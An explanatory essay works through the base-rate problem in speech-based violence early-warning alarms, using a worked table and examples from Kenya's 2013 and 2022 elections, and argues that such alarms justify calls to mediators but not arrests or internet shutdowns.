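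Suppose a country has 192 districts. Over a year, that makes about 10,000 district-weeks, and serious violence breaks out in 20 of them. An alarm based on online speech catches 15 of the 20, and wrongly goes off in 5% of the others.

| | Violence | No violence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 15 | 499 | 514 |
| No alarm | 5 | 9,481 | 9,486 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

Only 15 of the 514 alarms, or about 3%, are correct, because violent weeks are rare. Most posts flagged by a classifier are harmless for the same reason, since harmful posts are rare too. For half the alarms to be correct, the system could give a false alarm in no more than 0.15% of peaceful weeks.

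The alarm does help predict violence. Violence follows about one in 34 alarms, compared with one in 500 district-weeks overall and one in 1,900 without an alarm. But 20 outbreaks are too few to measure the alarm's performance precisely. It caught 15 of them, so its long-run detection rate could be anywhere from about half to 90%.

Local knowledge can make an alarm more reliable. Suppose 12 of the 20 outbreaks happen in just 200 district-weeks, around elections in towns with a history of violence. With the same error rates, the system would give nine correct alarms and about nine false ones. But elections also produce more angry posts that don't lead to violence, as Kenya's did in 2013. If that tripled the rate of false alarms, only about a quarter of alarms would be correct.

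### What an alarm could justify

A response has to be worth making even though the alarm is probably false. Phoning a local mediator after each of the 514 alarms would mean about ten calls a week across the country. The mediator could find out whether a rumour was true and whether a crowd was gathering. A report of a gathering crowd would be a much better reason to send police to protect a neighbourhood than the alarm itself.

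Kenyan organisations have tried responses of this kind. Around the 2013 election, Sisi ni Amani, a peace group, sent more than 680,000 text messages to its 65,000 subscribers. Its staff followed the news for possible triggers, such as long queues and broken equipment at polling stations, and texted people in the area to ask for patience. Volunteers from each area checked the wording first. In a later survey, 92% of respondents thought the messages had helped, but people who liked the messages were probably more likely to respond.

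The United Nations funded a $1 million early warning project for Kenya's 2022 election. UNDP's *PBF Project Progress Report* (2023) describes AI tools that flagged over 900 cases of hate speech, incitement and false information. Code for Africa, one of the organisations involved, worked on combining existing lexicons, according to *Online Election Monitoring in Kenya* (CfA, 2022). The project also paid for monitors in ten counties and trained women in three northern counties as mediators. From July to September, a national peace platform received reports of 215 incidents, and organisations responded to 164 of them. UNDP reports "significant peacebuilding results", but these figures don't measure whether the responses prevented attacks.

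Even mild responses have drawbacks. Mediators who receive 34 calls for every outbreak may stop taking the calls seriously. Appeals for peace can also seem partisan. In Kenya in 2013, many supporters of the losing candidate, Raila Odinga, came to associate the word "peace" with inaction and with support for his opponent. Benesch reports that some Kenyans felt the campaign against violence had suppressed legitimate dissent.

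An alarm could not justify arrests, because it gives the probability of violence in a district, which is not evidence that any particular person has committed a crime. A prosecutor would still have to show that someone's words met the legal test for incitement.

The case for shutting down the internet is just as weak. If the government cut off a district for a week after each alarm, it would do so 499 times when no violence was coming. There is no good evidence that a shutdown would help in the other 15 cases, and it could stop the mediator from reaching the people who needed a warning.
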